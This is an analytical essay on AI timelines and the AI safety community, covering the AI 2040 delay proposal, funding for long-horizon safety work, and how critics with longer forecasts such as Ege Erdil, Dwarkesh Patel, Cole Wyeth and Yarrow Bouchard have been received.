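People can also try to change when superintelligence arrives, not just prepare for it. The date in the title of *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it by ten years.

Its authors still had short timelines when they wrote it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. Its authors give something like their plan only a 5–20% chance of happening. Thomas Larsen, one of them, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that they wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

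The scenario presents short timelines as a reason to lengthen them. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade, but thinks they might manage it with help from a very large number of trustworthy AI researchers. The agreement would make slow work much more valuable by protecting it from being overtaken by superintelligence.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the delay shouldn't last fifty years. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A country that had secretly kept 1.5% of its AI chips might build superintelligence after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until anyone with a small cluster of computers could train a dangerous system. The plan therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

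Alexander acknowledges that if AI is on course to produce only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter. A modest chance of early superintelligence could justify preparing the plan, for example by developing the equipment inspectors would need, but governments would presumably want the chance to be much higher before putting it into effect.

### Who pays for slow work?

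Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of AI safety funding by how long the work takes to become useful. There are no reliable figures for how much goes to basic theory, academic training or new institutions in case AI comes late, so nobody can say whether the split between short-term and long-term work is closer to 60 to 40 or 95 to 5.

The evidence is thin and mixed. Some funders have reportedly rejected work on enhancing human intelligence because timelines were short. Alexander recently recommended grants for data-centre monitoring technology that he expects to take one or two years to develop. However, EA Funds says the Transformative AI Fund that is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund will support field-building as well as technical safety and governance. Field-building can be slow, but it also includes courses that prepare people for jobs within months.

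Ord's impression is that people working on the AI transition already hedge strongly against early arrival, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it, though Ord admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. A commenter on the essay had almost the opposite impression. The commenter wrote that many people were researching problems other than alignment in ways that would help only if timelines were long, and that hardly any of their reports addressed how to solve those problems if timelines were short.

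## What has become of safety researchers with longer timelines

Slow work depends on people who think there may be time to finish it. Some researchers and commentators have publicly argued that the AI safety community's forecasts for advanced AI were too early. Several of them have since moved their own forecasts earlier, and the best known now works for Google.

### What would count as being heard

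Researchers with long timelines are *heard* if other safety researchers invite them to speak, publish them and respond to the substance of their arguments. They are *sidelined* if nobody answers them, or if funders and employers turn them away because of their timelines. They are *absent* if there are too few of them to find. Researchers still count as heard if others consider their arguments carefully and reject them.

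Expecting AGI to take decades is different from rejecting the risk. Two researchers could both expect it in 2055, and one could spend a career trying to make it safe while the other thinks the usual arguments about human extinction are wrong whatever the date. If a safety organisation won't hire the second because they think its mission is mistaken, we learn little about how it treats long timelines.

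### Ege Erdil's argument

Erdil has made the most detailed case for longer timelines. *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (Erdil and Barnett, 2025), a March 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, covers their disagreement. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's median at 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year, presumably as a result of AGI. A month later, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years for a different milestone, the full automation of remote work, and a 30% chance of it within ten. Erdil noted that most of the world would find this aggressive, but that people in AI often treat one to ten years as the "default position" that others have to argue against.

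Erdil asks which trend people are extrapolating when they expect AGI in a few years. No benchmark measures how close AI is to automating remote work, and extrapolating the share of American income that goes to workers would put AGI a century or more away. Erdil prefers the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry and publishes its accounts every quarter. He estimates that the world's remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year. Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years if it kept growing by the same percentage, but would take about 250 years if it kept adding $20 billion to its annual rate every quarter, as it had since early 2023.

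Erdil expects something in between. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, and growth slowed tenfold after the dotcom crash. A simplified calculation shows how much the size of the slowdown matters. Suppose revenue has to double eight times and the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate falls by a fraction *f* with each doubling, each doubling takes 1/(1 − *f*) times as long as the one before.

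| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years for eight doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | 20 |
| 30% | 38 |

Erdil favours a fall of about 30%, but writes that the exact figure isn't essential because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade timeline. That seems too strong, since a 10% fall in this version delays automation by only four years.

Erdil's median also draws on his expectation that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips could together do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. If a brain does 10¹⁵, eight billion brains do 8 × 10²⁴, which is 2,000 times as much. Erdil calculates that if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, there will be more than enough computing power in 20 years. Nobody knows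 how many operations a second it takes to match a brain, so this estimate could be much too high or much too low.

People with short timelines often answer that such trends will break once AI can do AI research. Erdil doubts that AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own software, without many more chips or much more real-world data. He argues that research is messier than writing code and that experiments need computing power as well as ideas. But he called these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

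Early evidence goes against the revenue argument. Erdil said he would be surprised if AI revenue kept doubling every year for eight years. The leading AI companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and had more than tripled again by July 2026. That covers only a year and a half, and growth could still slow sharply.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In April 2025, Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, which planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do people's jobs. Their stated aim was to fully automate the economy. Fortune's *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the public reaction. According to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), an Epoch AI director posted that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted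 for their birthday.

Many safety researchers and effective altruists were angry, mainly because people who had worked at an organisation with AI safety funding were now using what they had learned to speed AI up. They seldom objected to the founders' timelines. One LessWrong user called it a burning of the commons, because people would no longer feel able to talk freely to forecasting organisations. Barnett wrote that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a sellout and a traitor. Others defended the founders, pointing out that they had been open about their doubts and that nobody had shown they had broken a promise.

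The argument about hiring is more relevant to long timelines. Some commenters concluded that organisations should check more carefully whether their forecasters share their values. An Epoch AI employee replied that this was likely to create an intellectual bubble. Another critic asked how anyone could forecast AGI well if they hired only people committed to short timelines.

Screening applicants for concern about AI risk could disproportionately exclude people with long timelines, even if no employer asked about timelines. In an invented example, 100 people apply for forecasting jobs, 20 with long timelines and 80 with short ones. If 12 of the 20 doubt the risk but only 16 of the 80 do, turning away all the doubters leaves 8 people with long timelines and 64 with short ones. The share with long timelines falls from 20% to 11%. There is no public evidence that safety organisations changed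 their hiring after Mechanize.

Erdil is closer to the people who reject the usual case for AI risk than to worried researchers who expect a long wait. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in November 2025 to answer critics of their work who thought it would destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community had no single standard argument to respond to. After a user reposted the essay on the EA Forum, one reader there objected to their demand for empirical evidence.

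The founders have done well outside AI safety. In August 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. In September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Google had completed the deal to take on Mechanize's staff (*谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板*, 2026). By November, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind.

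### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

Patel brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together for a podcast that month. He had expected a debate, but they agreed on much more than he had thought they would, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median forecast for full automation was now 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel's summary gives Erdil's probability as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as more than 50%. In the discussion itself, Erdil was a little more cautious, saying perhaps 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

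Erdil has also moved towards Kokotajlo on this point. In April 2025 he estimated a 10% chance over ten years, or about 1% a year. His later estimate was a 10–20% chance over three years, or 3.5–7% a year. The two estimates describe slightly different events, so the comparison is rough, but he seems to consider an explosion in any given year several times as likely as he did before.

The best-known opponent of short timelines has a median of 2040, which is fourteen years away and therefore short by the twenty-year standard. That is later than most of the dates that safety leaders gave in February 2026, but within their range. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even a 20% chance is high enough that people need a plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well may take a global treaty. They still disagree about how well very powerful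 AI would treat people, and Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

Kokotajlo and Erdil's predictions for 2027 should be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot that folds laundry at about human speed.

Erdil clearly has an audience, at least among the forecasters he disagrees with most. Jane Street had also billed him for the October 2026 debate that Patel advertised. But these invitations came from a podcaster and a trading firm, so they are weak evidence of whether safety organisations consult him when they plan.

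### Two people who changed their minds

Patel, a commentator rather than a safety researcher, was an influential doubter of short timelines. For a year and a half he had argued that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them much less useful than they look. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. That estimate isn't far from the safety leaders' median of 2033, so he had doubted that AGI was a few years away, but not that it was coming fairly soon.

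Patel's first reason is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in one summer. The METR result is better evidence because it measures progress rather than spending.

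His other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem. Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that it solved the problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand something, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model.

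Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers had identified its central idea, attention, before the 2017 transformer paper, and a friend of his who works in AI thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that kept combining known ideas and testing the results might find many more such improvements.

In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addressed Cindy Wu's objection that someone first has to choose what to measure, which is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Developers already rely on the first. The relativity test would give little guidance to a system that was nowhere near passing it.

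Wu also doubted that AI could produce the data that better models need. Patel had spent tens of thousands of dollars or more on a study comparing datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in early training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects AI to be able to do it too.

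Patel still thinks that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and he says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. However, he now expects automated researchers to fix these weaknesses quickly, making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Patel's change of mind isn't entirely independent of the people he now agrees with. He says he had been debating the question with others, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped him research and write much of the essay. But Patel's reasons are public, and some of them are events that would have surprised him no matter whom he had talked to.

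Cole Wyeth, who posts on LessWrong, had a median estimate for AGI between the mid-2030s and 2040, but was still "appropriately terrified" of it arriving around 2030 (*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, 2025). METR had extrapolated that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Wyeth thought the trend didn't support superintelligence before 2030, because inventing important new ideas takes people at least a month and possibly as long as a PhD.

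Wyeth also thought it was circular to reply, as people commonly did, that AI coders will speed up AI research and so make the trend steeper. He argued that this helps only if rapid trial and error can lead to AGI, which was the point in dispute. He worried that treating early AGI as nearly certain would make the community look crazy if it set off a false alarm, and would discourage people from building careers whose benefits come later. He was surprised to be the only one making a point he considered obvious, and wrote that this raised questions about "our group epistemics".

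Many people replied to Wyeth, including some who wrote the AI 2027 scenario. They said they had nearly finished the scenario before METR's paper came out, and they explained how their forecast departed from its trend. One of them said that METR's graph had come as a slight relief and had moved their median later. Others thought Wyeth was applying a double standard by rejecting METR's graph for having too few points while taking interest rates seriously. A more sympathetic reader found it hard to pull people out of the belief that AGI was coming, since it is difficult to stay calm while discussing whether you may die in two years.

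In 2026 Wyeth added a note to the top of the post that read, "It looks like I was wrong!" The community had heard his case, but he no longer makes it because he changed his mind.

### Critics on the forums

Other critics have said more directly that the community talks itself into early dates. The most persistent is Yarrow Bouchard, who once helped run a university effective altruism group. Her April 2025 post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* accused people of simply saying smaller and smaller numbers to one another. It has a net vote score of +35 and drew long replies, including an offer to bet against short timelines.

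In November 2025, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, arguing that current systems learn slowly and inefficiently.

Bouchard published twenty posts on the EA Forum between late October 2025 and early October 2026. Half of them scored 14 or lower, but only one had a negative score. Together they received 325 comments, though some were probably her own replies.

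| Subject of the post | Date | Score | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars are not nearly a solved problem | December 2025 | 56 | 13 |
| How effective altruists should respond when the AI bubble pops | December 2025 | 39 | 76 |
| The error in the LEAP survey | November 2025 | 39 | 21 |
| Scaling won't lead to general intelligence | November 2025 | 8 | 31 |
| Early and recent effective altruism compared | June 2026 | −7 | 20 |
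| "Sloppy research" behind fears of superhuman AI | October 2026 | 14 | 8 |

Bouchard has not been ignored. Her criticism in one post also led the Forecasting Research Institute, a leading forecasting organisation, to reword its report on LEAP. Judging by the scores, readers seem to have liked her specific complaints better than her broad ones, but with only a few posts this could easily be chance.

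Replying to Bouchard, one commenter agreed that effective altruists overestimate how close AGI is and will lose credibility for it, but thought her evidence too weak for her level of confidence. She often cites a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The commenter pointed out that many people who say "unlikely" may still mean more than 10%, which would be enough to justify working on the problem. Another commenter wrote that effective altruists believe AGI may come soon because the evidence supports it, but worried that this would sound one-sided.

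Bouchard's confidence looks much harder to defend now. Her April 2025 post relied partly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that most people find easy but AI did very badly on at the time. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% the following month. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. That removes one of her main pieces of evidence, though it doesn't prove AGI is near.

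Her complaints have also changed with the forecasts. In April 2025 she objected that the community's timelines were getting shorter. By December, in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, she was accusing people of kicking the can down the road, since the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast from 2027 to 2028 and then 2029, and Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033. The forecasts did shift both ways, and a group that revises its dates in both directions will give critics material for both complaints, even if every revision is reasonable.

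*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, made a more technical criticism of the evidence for one of those revisions. It argued that safety researchers were making huge changes to their timelines and research priorities because of a single graph. In 2025, the best models could do tasks that take people between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. With so few tasks, a handful of lucky successes could change the estimate a lot. METR has since improved its measurements, but they show a faster trend than before.

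People have replied to Bouchard, but she has still left the community. In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, she writes that the focus on AGI has got "completely out of hand" and has left her disappointed and alienated. She says the movement she wanted to belong to existed until about 2017 or 2018. If others feel the same and leave without writing about it, surveys of the people who remain will show more agreement, even if nobody has changed their mind or excluded anyone.

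### The "normal technology" view

The most prominent academic critics of short timelines come from outside AI safety. They publish under the title *AI as Normal Technology*, and one of them, Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society much as other technologies have. In 2024 the critics wrote that estimates of existential risk from AI were too unreliable to guide policy.

In May, Cotra (2026) answered them in *Science and speculation*. She strongly disagrees with them about AI itself but has more sympathy for this argument than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court, which, because real judges have biases, excludes some evidence that would help a perfectly rational judge. Strict rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but she thinks it took about eighty years for anything like a scientific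 consensus to form. Cotra still wants to keep the rules, because she expects loosening them would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good AI regulation.

Cotra accepts that arguments about superintelligence are speculative, but she doesn't think that makes them wrong. She worries that AI is moving too fast for science to keep up. METR found in an experiment that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat the experiment with tools from late 2025, programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra hopes researchers can still agree on enough facts to support serious technical standards in time.

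This answer is substantive and generous, but it deals with how much evidence a government needs before it acts and doesn't address Kapoor's reasons for expecting AI to spread slowly. The invitation to discuss those reasons again came from the media, when the podcast Hard Fork (2026) hosted Kapoor and Kokotajlo before a live audience in San Francisco in June.

### Who is left

No one has reliably counted the AI safety researchers whose median date for AGI is still after 2046. Erdil, Patel and Wyeth all expect it sooner, and none of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a date after 2046. The forum writer Vasco Grilo broadly agreed with Erdil's timelines when sharing Erdil and Barnett's podcast in 2025, but Erdil has since changed his dates.

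Some safety researchers had longer timelines in 2017, when two of the eight medians that Ord collected at the Future of Humanity Institute were 2054 and 2079. The staff who gave them may have since changed their minds, left the field or stopped talking about dates.

A random survey of people who recently published AI safety papers, including academics, would be a better way to find the rest than looking at public forecasts. It would ask each person for their median date. If none of 300 respondents gave a date after 2046, it would be fairly safe to conclude that researchers with such long timelines make up less than 1% of the field. If ten did, that would show that these researchers exist but rarely speak up or get invited.

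On the evidence so far, people who argue publicly for later dates are being heard. Prominent forecasters reply to them in detail, appear alongside them and occasionally correct their own work in response. Median estimates later than 2046 seem to be absent among the leaders closest to effective altruism, but may not be among academics.

The claim that researchers with longer timelines have been sidelined is the hardest to judge, because exclusion usually happens in private. No employer or funder in these cases turned someone down for having a late median forecast. People attacked the founders of Mechanize for speeding up AI, and Bouchard left a movement whose priorities she rejected. The closest evidence is the report that several funders refused to support work on enhancing human intelligence because they thought timelines were short. But they rejected the project for being slow, and the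 applicant's median may have been as early as theirs.

Hiring and grant records would help settle whether researchers with longer timelines are less likely to be hired or funded. Funders could ask applicants for their timelines, hide the answers from reviewers, and later compare success rates between applicants with short and long timelines whose projects were of similar quality. This comparison would still miss people who expect AGI in 2060 and never apply because they assume nobody would fund them.
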